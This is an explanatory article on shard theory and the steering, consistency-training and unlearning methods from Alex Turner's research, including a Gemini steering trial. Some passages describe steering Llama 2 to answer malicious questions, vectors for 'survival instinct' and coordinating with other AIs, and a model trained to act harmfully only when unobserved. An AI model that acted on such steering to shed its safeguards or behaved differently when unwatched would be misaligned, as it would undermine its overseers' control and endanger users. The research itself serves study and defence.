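# Methods from shard theory research at Google DeepMind: activation steering, gradient routing and unlearning

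## Shard theory, its researchers and Google DeepMind

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a person or an artificial neural network, comes to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022. In their view, many learned influences, which they call shards, shape the system's decisions, rather than one fixed goal. Each shard is active only in certain kinds of situation. Turner soon left theory for experiments on neural networks, and from November 2023 to June 2026 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models.

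The methods Turner worked on in those years, with colleagues at the lab and junior researchers outside it, mostly act on a network's internals. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering numbers that the model computes while it runs. One version of consistency training teaches a model to keep those numbers steady when someone adds irrelevant or manipulative text to a question. Gradient routing controls which part of a network changes in response to which training data. Unlearning is meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, from a model that already has it. Turner's group added a second step, distillation, in which a fresh model learns to copy the outputs of the model that went through unlearning.

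### Activations, weights and gradients

Gemini and most other large language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the current vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result to what was there before. For the token at position $t$, the step from layer $l$ to the next is

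$$x_{t,l+1} = x_{t,l} + f_l(x_{1,l}, \dots, x_{t,l})$$

where $f_l$ is whatever the layer has learned to compute. It can draw on earlier tokens as well as the current one, which is how the word "it" can pick up information from a noun ten words back. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) follow earlier work in describing it as the transformer's central communication channel, which every layer reads from and writes to. They also note that the vector's individual entries usually don't correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

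A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) write $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ for the residual stream activations at position $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ processes the prompt $p$. This notation distinguishes the activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt, from the weights, which are stored settings that change only when the model is trained further.

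Training changes the weights by means of gradients. The model makes a prediction, and a loss function measures how bad it was. (For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next.) The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. An update then moves every weight a small step the other way:

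$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. The procedure for computing all these slopes works backwards from the loss through the layers, hence its name, backpropagation.

Suppose a weight $w = 0.5$ multiplies an incoming activation of 2, so the output is 1, and the right answer is 3. With squared error, the loss is 4 and its gradient with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (1-3) \times 2 = -8$. At a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. If the incoming activation had been 0, the gradient would also have been 0 and the weight would not have changed. Likewise, in a large network, ignoring refinements such as momentum and weight decay, an example does not change any weight of this kind whose input was 0 while the network processed it.

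### Shard theory in brief

Pope and Turner describe a similar process in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), written when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of somebody who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Enough of these episodes create an influence on later decisions, which is strongest in situations like the ones that formed it.

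*Shard Theory*, a collection of essays that Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began on the forum LessWrong that July, includes "Reward is not the optimization target", a title that sums up the whole approach fairly well. Reward led the person in the example to care about the friend, but the person doesn't necessarily want reward itself.

Turner has since boiled the theory down to three claims about systems trained by deep learning:

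1. What the system does is a function of intermediate abstractions that it computes, for instance whether a sentence has to do with cars.
2. Influences on its decisions specialise according to those abstractions. A language model might learn to write more warmly whenever its internal "cars" feature is active. The circuits that exert such influences are the shards.
3. The system's overall behaviour comes from the shards acting together as an ensemble.

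To predict how someone will behave on seeing their mother again, Turner would ask which shards the meeting is likely to activate, rather than which action best serves some fixed life goal. He would consider, for example, how the last visit went and whether the person is shy or tired. The same reasoning could explain why people tend to care more about those they can see. The circuits for caring about a friend mostly formed while the friend was in view, so seeing the friend activates them most reliably.

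If that is roughly how a trained network works, a developer who dislikes its behaviour has options besides writing a better objective. A shard responds to some internal feature, so changing that feature while the model runs should strengthen or weaken the shard. Training builds shards out of computation that was active at the time, so controlling which parts of the network are updated might let a developer choose in advance where a shard forms, and perhaps delete it later. Neither method requires a complete specification of the model's goals. Turner thinks an AI with a flawed mixture of shards could still be acceptable, and that human welfare would weigh more in its decisions the stronger its well-aligned shards are.

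This inference has a gap, though, because the three claims don't imply that a shard has a tidy location in a network, or that someone can push on one shard without disturbing the rest. Only experiments can show that. Successful steering is also weak evidence for the theory, since steering might work well on a network that has no shards in any interesting sense. MATS's *Team Shard*, the recruiting page of the research group that Turner mentors, credits the theory with helping to unlock steering vectors. That may well be true, but the theory could have helped without being correct.

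Readers on LessWrong had other complaints. One granted that most of the theory was at least approximately right but thought that almost none of the right parts were new, since researchers on predictive processing and on minds with several internal agents had described them already. Another worried about deception: if reinforcement builds values, it will also strengthen any behaviour that tricks people into approving. A defender answered that, if shard theory is correct, processes of this general type are the only ones known to have produced human-compatible values at all. (The same answer left room for the possibility that brains and artificial networks differ in some way that spoils the parallel.)

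In October 2024, Turner still considered the theory broadly correct, but he wished he had stated its claims more crisply and called it a "frame". He also thought it fit chatbots less naturally than agents, which act towards ends in some environment. One can point to plausible shards in a maze-solving network, but he found it harder to say what the shards were in Gemini Pro. He still thought the idea was a productive way to think about language models. Most of the later methods concern language models, so their connection to shard theory is looser than the group's name suggests. The theory remains informal, and Team Shard still invites applicants, on its page, to make it more mathematically rigorous.

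### From theory to experiments

As a doctoral student, Turner proved theorems about when an optimal decision-maker will tend to seek power. He has since said he feels conflicted about those papers because they treat reward as the agent's goal. He sometimes fantasises about retracting one of them.

At the end of 2022, Turner gave up theory for experiments. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch had persuaded him that arguing on the internet wasn't very productive. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to do something that other people didn't know how to do, then show them. Critch said that someone would eventually ask how he had done it, and Turner could then bring up shard theory.

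In January 2023, while studying a network that guides a simulated mouse through mazes, Turner found the "cheese vector", a change to the network's activations that made the mouse ignore its cheese. He and a small team then tried a similar intervention on the language model GPT-2-XL. Turner found the cheese vector ten months before he joined Google DeepMind, so he brought the basic idea of steering with him.

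### The lab, the scholars and the other teams

Turner joined the lab in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2023. He lists himself on the Scalable Alignment team in his LessWrong profile. According to the hiring notice *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, that team and the Alignment team evolved into the current AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Turner left on 9 June 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon, as he explained in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He adds in the longer *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he has not gone to a competitor.

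Turner has also mentored at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) since the winter of 2023, before the lab hired him. MATS is a training programme in which people who want to enter the field do research under an outside mentor. His group is called Team Shard, a name older than his mentorship. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, came out of a Team Shard that worked under John Wentworth. Turner runs the current group with Alex Cloud, a former scholar who is now at Anthropic. They discuss project ideas with each scholar, then hold weekly individual meetings and a team lunch. Between meetings, they expect scholars to work most things out for themselves.

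An earlier MATS mentor page, *Alex Turner*, lists the maze experiments under the programme's third cohort, a refinement of steering called contrastive activation addition under the fourth, and gradient routing under the sixth. The fifth cohort, in the winter of 2024, was the first to start after Turner joined Google DeepMind, and its main product was a way of finding steering vectors without labelled examples. The seventh, in the winter of 2025, produced unlearning followed by distillation.

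A paper from these years with Turner's name on it may or may not be Google DeepMind research. The best guide is the affiliations listed on the paper. The consistency training paper lists the same single affiliation for all five authors, and Turner has stated that they did the work at Google DeepMind. They could also finetune Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights Google has not released. Turner's trial of trained steering vectors on Gemini, which he ran with his colleague Mark Kurzeja, was also Google DeepMind research.

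In the first version of the gradient routing paper, by contrast, the four core authors give MATS as their affiliation, and the author list does not connect Turner with Google DeepMind, although he had worked there for months. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) state in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that they did the research during the MATS programme. They list MATS and three American universities as affiliations, placing Turner under MATS without mentioning his employer. This evidence does not justify calling either method a Google DeepMind method.

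The MATS papers are also based on much smaller models. Cloud and colleagues made their most thorough unlearning comparison on a transformer with 28 million parameters (weights), and their largest model had 700 million. Lee and colleagues ran their language experiments at 100 million. Results at that size are informative but may not carry over to a commercial model.

Authors' affiliations don't show which methods the lab went on to use, since a mentor can bring his scholars' ideas to work and a paper by five employees can go unused. Google DeepMind's other safety teams have also done research without Turner, some of it on the same techniques. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes a group with subteams for scalable oversight and for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do, and a separate branch for frontier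 safety. The divisions inside the lab are not strict, and Rohin Shah, one of the group's leaders, also co-wrote the consistency training paper. In July 2026, a month after Turner left, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production.

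## Activation addition: how a steering vector is made and applied

Activation addition (ActAdd) changes what a language model writes without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The user records the model's activations on two contrasting texts and subtracts one set from the other. The difference is the steering vector, which the user adds to the model's activations while it processes another text. Because the weights don't change, the model returns to normal as soon as the user stops adding the vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) and tried it first on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019.

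The term "steering vector" in activation addition comes from Subramani and colleagues. *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) credits their 2022 work with the first formal use of a learned steering vector. In 2023, Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, which pushes selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) towards truthful answers.

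### The steps

Suppose the aim is to make the model's text more loving. The user picks a prompt $p_+$ that has the wanted property, here the single word "Love", and a similar prompt $p_-$ that has the opposite one, here "Hate". If one prompt is longer, spaces fill out the other until both have the same number of tokens. The model runs on each, and the user saves the residual stream just before some layer $l$. Subtracting then gives the steering vector (strictly, one vector for each token position $t$):

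$$v_t = h_{t,l}(p_+) - h_{t,l}(p_-)$$

Next the model receives the text that it is meant to continue, $p^*$. It runs as usual up to layer $l$, where the user adds the steering vector, multiplied by a coefficient $c$:

$$h'_{t,l}(p^*) = h_{t,l}(p^*) + c\,v_t$$

The remaining layers then process the altered values. "Love" is a single token, so the addition changes only one position near the start of the prompt, but the effect spreads to later positions because these layers process each position using information from earlier ones.

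Each of these vectors has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations are $(2, 1, 0)$ for "Love" and $(-1, 1, 1)$ for "Hate". The difference is $(3, 0, -1)$. The middle entries cancel, as they should if they represent something the two words share, such as being a capitalised English word. With a coefficient of 5, the user adds $(15, 0, -5)$. If the prompt is "I hate you because" and the activations at "I" are $(1, 4, 2)$, they become $(16, 4, -3)$.

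The subtraction matters in practice. When Turner and colleagues added the activations for "Love" alone, GPT-2-XL went on producing insults.

### Choosing the layer, coefficient and position

No theory gives the right settings, so people search for them. Turner and colleagues made a "weddings" vector and added it before each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers in turn. It had an effect at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and got weaker after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. More abstract subjects seemed to need a later layer. For example, a vector for conspiracy theories worked best at layer 23. Settings that suited one vector usually suited similar vectors in the same model, which saves some of the searching.

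The coefficient can be surprisingly large. At a coefficient of 1, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector is about as long as the activations it modifies, yet the team used it successfully at 10. GPT-2-XL's layers rescale their input to a standard length, so the effect depends on the vector's size relative to the original activations. At a coefficient of 10, roughly 90% of the next layer's input at that position comes from the steering vector and 10% from the prompt.

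Too high a coefficient can make the text incoherent. A vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation gave readable results at 4, but at 100 GPT-2-XL produced broken phrases such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". The limit differs between vectors. The anger vector still gave readable prose at 2,000, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

The ActAdd experiments normally lined the vector up with the start of the prompt. Moving it later strengthened the effect, raising the average number of wedding words per completion from 0.70 at the front to 0.81 in the middle and 0.87 at the end. But adding it at the very end broke the grammar. After "I went up to my friend and said", the most likely next words included "party", "ceremony" and "dress". The model predicts the next word from the last position, and the layers above probably had too little chance to combine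 the vector with the rest of the sentence.

### The cheese vector

Turner's first steering vector came from a much simpler network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that another team had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. After training, the cheese could be anywhere, and the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

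Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some square. Using three distances, they predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict the choice when they controlled for the number of steps along the path. This is roughly what shard theory would predict, since the cheese's influence depended on how close it looked.

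To make the cheese vector, the team ran the network on a maze with the cheese in it, ran it again on the same maze without the cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They used the 32,768 activations at a point about halfway through the network. Subtracting the vector in 100 mazes greatly lowered the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding it had no effect. The team also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version that extended further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

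Adding the cheese vector had no effect, though it should have if the vector controlled how strongly the network pursues cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often made the network behave as if the cheese were not there. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. The vector therefore seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular location rather than a motive to pursue it. This fits shard theory, since shards respond to such features, but it fits equally well with any account in which a network must detect cheese before approaching it.

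The same study found that 11 of the network's 128 channels, or grids of activations, tracked the cheese's position. When the team replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze whose cheese lay elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese lay in the same place. Setting a single activation to 5.5 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, although squares far from the usual route to the corner were hard to target. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the team hadn't found.

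### "Love" minus "Hate" in GPT-2-XL

After seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. The best-known early example is the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

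Turner and colleagues disclosed that they generated three completions for each demonstration and printed the one they liked best, so these examples are better than the method's typical output. They also reported failures. After an hour's work, they had not found a vector for speaking French. A vector meant to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced garbled text instead. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked in GPT-2-XL, but the same words in lower case had little effect, and the capitalised version failed in the larger Llama-1-13B.

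Their controls are more informative. One worry was that the vector merely inserts an extra word into the prompt. To test this, the team took the raw vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" from the model's input, before any layer had processed them, and added the difference at layer 20. The text got little or no angrier, so an effective vector must depend mostly on processing in the earlier layers. The team also tried random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. These disturbed the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did but produced no recognisable change of subject or mood, which shows that the vector's direction matters as well as the size of the disturbance.

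The researchers measured side effects with perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts a text better. The weddings vector cut GPT-2-XL's perplexity on sentences about weddings by 12.5% and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. It also had a negligible effect on the model's performance on a test of general knowledge.

To test sentiment, the team asked two newer models from Meta, OPT and LLaMA-3, to continue film reviews in the opposite mood. The love vector raised the success rate for turning negative reviews positive from 44.5% to 56.4% in OPT and from 41.7% to 66.9% in LLaMA-3. The text became less fluent in both models, and its perplexity, as scored by another model, more than doubled. Turner and colleagues called their result the state of the art, but the 66.9% came from a newer model than any of the rival methods had used. On OPT, the rival method PREADD reached 62.4%,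 although its text was about three times as disfluent as ActAdd's. ActAdd had a smaller effect on toxic language, lowering the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3.

### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

A steering vector made from one pair of prompts also captures incidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, addressed this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The method is usually called CAA.

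Each pair is a multiple-choice question with two answers, A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. The model reads the question twice, once with each letter at the end, and the user records the activations at the letter. If $D$ is the set of questions $q$, with $a_+$ the answer that shows the behaviour and $a_-$ the other one, the vector for layer $l$ is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,a_+,\,a_-) \in D} \big[\,h_l(q, a_+) - h_l(q, a_-)\,\big]$$

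Accidental differences that vary from question to question tend to cancel out in the average. The method then adds $v$, times a multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd changes only a few positions at the start.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, using 50 questions per behaviour that they had not used to make the steering vectors. Steering worked best a little before the middle of the network, at about layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour when steered at layer 13.

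| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
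| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of these shifts are sizeable for a method that takes less than five minutes on one GPU. The exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector slightly lowered the score.

Choosing between A and B is an artificial task, so the team also asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of 10. In the smaller model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the corrigibility score from 2.82 to 4.70. The refusal vector had practically no effect, with scores between 4.60 and 4.62 whether the team added it, subtracted it or left it out. The sycophancy vector did change the open-ended answers. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, the model called it a great idea with the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with the vector subtracted. Larger multipliers made the writing worse, so the team used small ones.

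Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA does minimal harm to general ability. They tested this on a two-option version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where guessing would score 0.5. The unsteered model assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. But the drop to 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Most of the other changes were smaller.

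### Steering vectors without labelled pairs

Both methods require the user to know in advance which behaviour to look for. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a MATS project from winter 2024 that Turner mentored, removes that requirement. The method starts with a random vector of fixed length, adds it at an early layer, and uses gradients to adjust it until it changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The idea is that a small change with a large effect on later activations probably acts on something the model uses. Different random starts lead to different vectors. In one test, the method trained 32 vectors on a single arithmetic prompt for a small model, Qwen-1.8B. Seven of them made the model write out its reasoning, and one of these seven raised the model's accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

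The training objective doesn't specify a behaviour, so someone has to train a batch of vectors and read the outputs to learn what each one does. Many only reword the model's usual answer. The length also has to fall in a "Goldilocks" range, since a vector that is too short does nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish. The method can also miss the behaviour a user most wants to find. When the project trained a model to swap addition and multiplication whenever a particular pair of numbers came up, no vector exposed the fault. A follow-up from that summer, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reported hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another that all had much the same effect. Making vectors orthogonal therefore doesn't guarantee different behaviours, and a vector that produces a behaviour isn't necessarily the model's only direction for it.

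### How reliably the vectors generalise

By 2026 the early optimism about steering vectors had faded. The average effects in the 2023 papers hid wide variation between inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that the same vector can work on some inputs and fail, or have the opposite effect, on others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompt formats for building vectors. All seven shifted behaviour in the intended direction on average, but individual results varied widely and often went the opposite way. No format was clearly best, and vectors built for the same behaviour from different formats often pointed in different directions.

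The averaging partly explains this. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences $(3, 0, -1)$ and $(2, 1, -1)$. These point in nearly the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction), so their average is a fair summary of both. If the second difference were instead $(-2, 1, 2)$, the average would be $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which resembles neither. The formula returns a vector in both cases, and the procedure includes no check that the pairs have a common direction.

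Braun and colleagues found that the more closely the differences in the training pairs line up, the better the vector steers. Steering also works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer form well-separated groups. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes the unreliability to behaviours that a single straight direction approximates poorly. Before relying on a vector, a user could measure how closely the differences line up and how well the groups separate. This would identify behaviours that steer badly but would not make them steer better.

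A vector can also work in the setting that produced it and fail elsewhere. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that results depend on the concept, the prompt wording, the dataset and the layer, and can get worse when the inputs change in ordinary ways. For a harder test in *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) built an honesty control from 800 pairs of simple sentences and tried it on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. Steering by plain subtraction failed entirely, while a version that Clark trained with gradients carried over to the dilemmas. Clark argues that subtraction finds what distinguishes honest from dishonest prompts, which may not be what controls the model's answers. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the trained method also intervenes in a more complicated way than adding a fixed vector.

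Training a vector directly can also avoid the need for contrasting examples. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when it appeared that nobody was watching. Those researchers had tried CAA using only prompts on which the model behaved well, but their vector led to harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. Adding the best vector trained on a single example turned 93.4% of the benign choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of the harmful choices benign. However, the results depended heavily on which example was used, and Clark likewise found that results varied between random starts. Training may find directions that subtracting activations misses, but users still have to test each vector on new inputs before trusting it.

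## The trial of trained steering vectors on Gemini

In 2024, Turner and Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5, Google's main language model at the time, to find out whether steering should be part of the lab's safety training. The first results were very good. But after Google updated the model, a prompt full of worked examples did at least as well as a steering vector, which ended the project. Turner and Kurzeja published an account in 2025 and called the result largely negative.

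They wanted to make Gemini more factual. A model often knows more than its answers show, and a method that brought out this knowledge would make each answer more reliable. Labs also use models to grade answers and to produce training data for later models, so a gain in accuracy could carry over to those models and leave people with less output to check. The project had three hypotheses:

1. Steering can raise performance beyond what finetuning and a few worked examples in the prompt achieve. Studies of smaller models, including the one that introduced CAA, had suggested this.
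2. Steering needs fewer trained parameters and fewer examples than finetuning. Some earlier work had managed with a few dozen labelled examples.
3. Steering is quicker to train and test, so it could serve as a rapid response when somebody discovers a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training).

### From averaged vectors to trained ones

CAA, which averages over many pairs of answers, had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not work on Gemini 1.5. Turner and Kurzeja therefore switched to bi-directional preference optimization, a method that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Its original abbreviation is BiPO, but the Gemini team called it BiDPO.

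Cao and colleagues had noticed that Llama 2's continuations could contradict the answers used to train CAA vectors. One training question for a "wealth-seeking" vector asks whether people who find buried gold should keep it secret (A) or tell the authorities (B). When the researchers put "(A)" after the question and added the vector, Llama 2 wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth. CAA takes its activations at the letter, so it records the model reading an answer that someone else has chosen. Those activations may differ from the ones that occur when the model is about to act that way itself. With harmful requests, the continuation contradicted the letter in nearly every training example.

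BiDPO instead trains the vector on questions that each have two full responses, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows the opposite. It adjusts the vector until adding it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and subtracting it does the reverse.

With a BiDPO vector added, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave helpful answers to 73% of malicious questions, compared with 0% with a CAA vector. Subtracting the BiDPO vector also defended against adversarial text added to the end of the questions. This text raised the attackers' success rate to 16%, and subtracting the BiDPO vector lowered it to 0%, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, BiDPO raised the score by about 15 percentage points and CAA by about 3.

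### The loss and one update

Cao and colleagues train the vector $v$ by minimising

$$L(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_T \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi(r_T \mid A_L(q))} \;-\; d\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_O \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi(r_O \mid A_L(q))}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $q$ is a question, $r_T$ the response that shows the target behaviour and $r_O$ the response that shows the opposite.
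- $A_L(q)$ stands for the activations at layer $L$ on all the tokens of the question. The same vector goes onto every token.
- $\pi$ is the probability that the rest of the model, from layer $L+1$ upwards, gives to a response.
- $d$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random, and sets whether the vector is added or subtracted.
- $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may drift from the original one. Cao and colleagues set it to 0.1.
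- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training examples and over both values of $d$.

Each fraction compares the steered model with the unsteered one. The form comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of finetuning a model on preferred and rejected answers. DPO changes the model's weights, so it needs a second, frozen copy for comparison. BiDPO changes only $v$, so one copy of the model is enough.

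Training starts with $v = 0$. The steered and unsteered models are then identical, both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. The gradient is not zero, though. If $g$ is the direction in activation space that most increases $\log \pi(r_T) - \log \pi(r_O)$, with the size of that slope, the gradient is

$$\nabla_v L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d\beta \cdot d\,g = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, g$$

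because $d^2 = 1$. The first update therefore moves $v$ towards the target response whichever sign came up.

Suppose, after some training, the vector is added ($d = +1$) on a new question. It raises the target response's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers the opposite response's from 0.40 to 0.20. The logarithms of the two probability ratios are 0.405 and −0.693. Their difference is 1.099, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.110. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.110)$, or 0.640, slightly lower than at the start. The optimiser computes the gradient of this loss with respect to $v$, averages it over the batch and takes another step. If $d = -1$ for the next batch, the model runs with $v$ subtracted, and the loss falls only if the opposite response has become relatively more likely.

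Turner and Kurzeja used batches of eight. For their multiple-choice data, the two responses were a correct and an incorrect answer. When they tested a vector during training, they rescaled it to about 5% of the average length of the residual stream at that layer, which is much weaker steering than in the GPT-2-XL experiments. The vector's size, its sign and the learning rate were the settings that mattered most.

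In a later comparison, plain DPO produced vectors that worked about as well, and the team recommended it as the simpler choice. The algebra above suggests that the random sign makes little difference while the vector is small, because the vector's effect on the model is then close to linear, and adding or subtracting it gives almost the same gradient.

### How small a steering vector is

The main alternative was LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small addition to each. For a $d_m \times d_m$ matrix, where $d_m$ is the length of the residual stream, a LoRA of rank $r$ trains two thin matrices with $2 d_m r$ numbers between them. A steering vector has $d_m$ numbers in total, because it acts at one layer.

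Turner and Kurzeja estimate that, for a 50-layer model, a LoRA of a commonly used rank trains about 12,800 times as many numbers as a steering vector. Their own experiments used rank-1 LoRAs that modified every layer, so they did not compare the vector with a LoRA 12,800 times its size. In a 50-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA would train 100 times as many numbers as the vector if it changed one square matrix per layer, and more if it changed several.

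### Version 1: a promising start

The team divided TruthfulQA's questions into 256 for training, 256 for validation and 304 for a final test. They used the multiple-choice form, in which each question has exactly one correct answer. They did most of the early work on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller model, and got similar results with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | Version 1 (Flash) | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
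| No steering | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| BiDPO vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and BiDPO together | 93.3% | no gain over LoRA |

On version 1, BiDPO gained 16 percentage points, nearly as much as LoRA's 17.8, though its vector has a tiny fraction of LoRA's parameters. Putting the same 256 questions in the prompt gained only 4 points.

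Other early results also favored steering. Some vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by about 11 points without lowering scores on a range of multiple-choice tests of general ability, and one of these vectors also improved one measure of sycophancy by 5 points. When Flash answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the answers in pairs, the steered model won 56.6% of the time. An unnamed internal client strongly preferred steered models to models with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text).

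One vector, trained with a single update on a single question, raised validation accuracy by 10.5 points. It changed scores on three other benchmarks by one point or less. Several other random starts raised validation accuracy by about 7 points.

When the model reasoned in writing before answering, the vectors raised its score only slightly on TruthfulQA and lowered it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team concluded that a product would need conditional steering, which adds the vector only to prompts that call for it.

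### Version 2: prompting catches up

Google's moderate update to Gemini 1.5 reversed nearly all of these findings. BiDPO raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, a slightly larger gain than before, but the updated models also learned better from examples in the prompt. With 256 examples, accuracy reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well.

The advantage in sample efficiency also disappeared. Training BiDPO on one example no longer produced a statistically significant gain, which the team could not explain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 examples. Vectors trained to preserve general ability transferred to other tests somewhat worse than a prompt with 32 examples. Steering now made the model's free-form answers slightly less truthful, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind themselves. The internal client, given a new vector for the new model, now strongly preferred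 the system prompt.

The TruthfulQA vector had apparently made version 1 much worse at HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise a made-up answer. It had first seemed to help, raising one score from 25% to 56%, but the team later discovered that their copy of the data had the correct and incorrect labels swapped. Since each question has only two possible verdicts, the model's actual accuracy had fallen from about 75% to about 44%.

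In hindsight, Turner and Kurzeja thought version 1 had simply been poor at learning from examples in its prompt, and that spotting this earlier would have saved them a lot of time. Turner had lost a bet on the outcome. He credited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who was sceptical about steering, with predicting the result better than he had.

### Which differences are larger than chance

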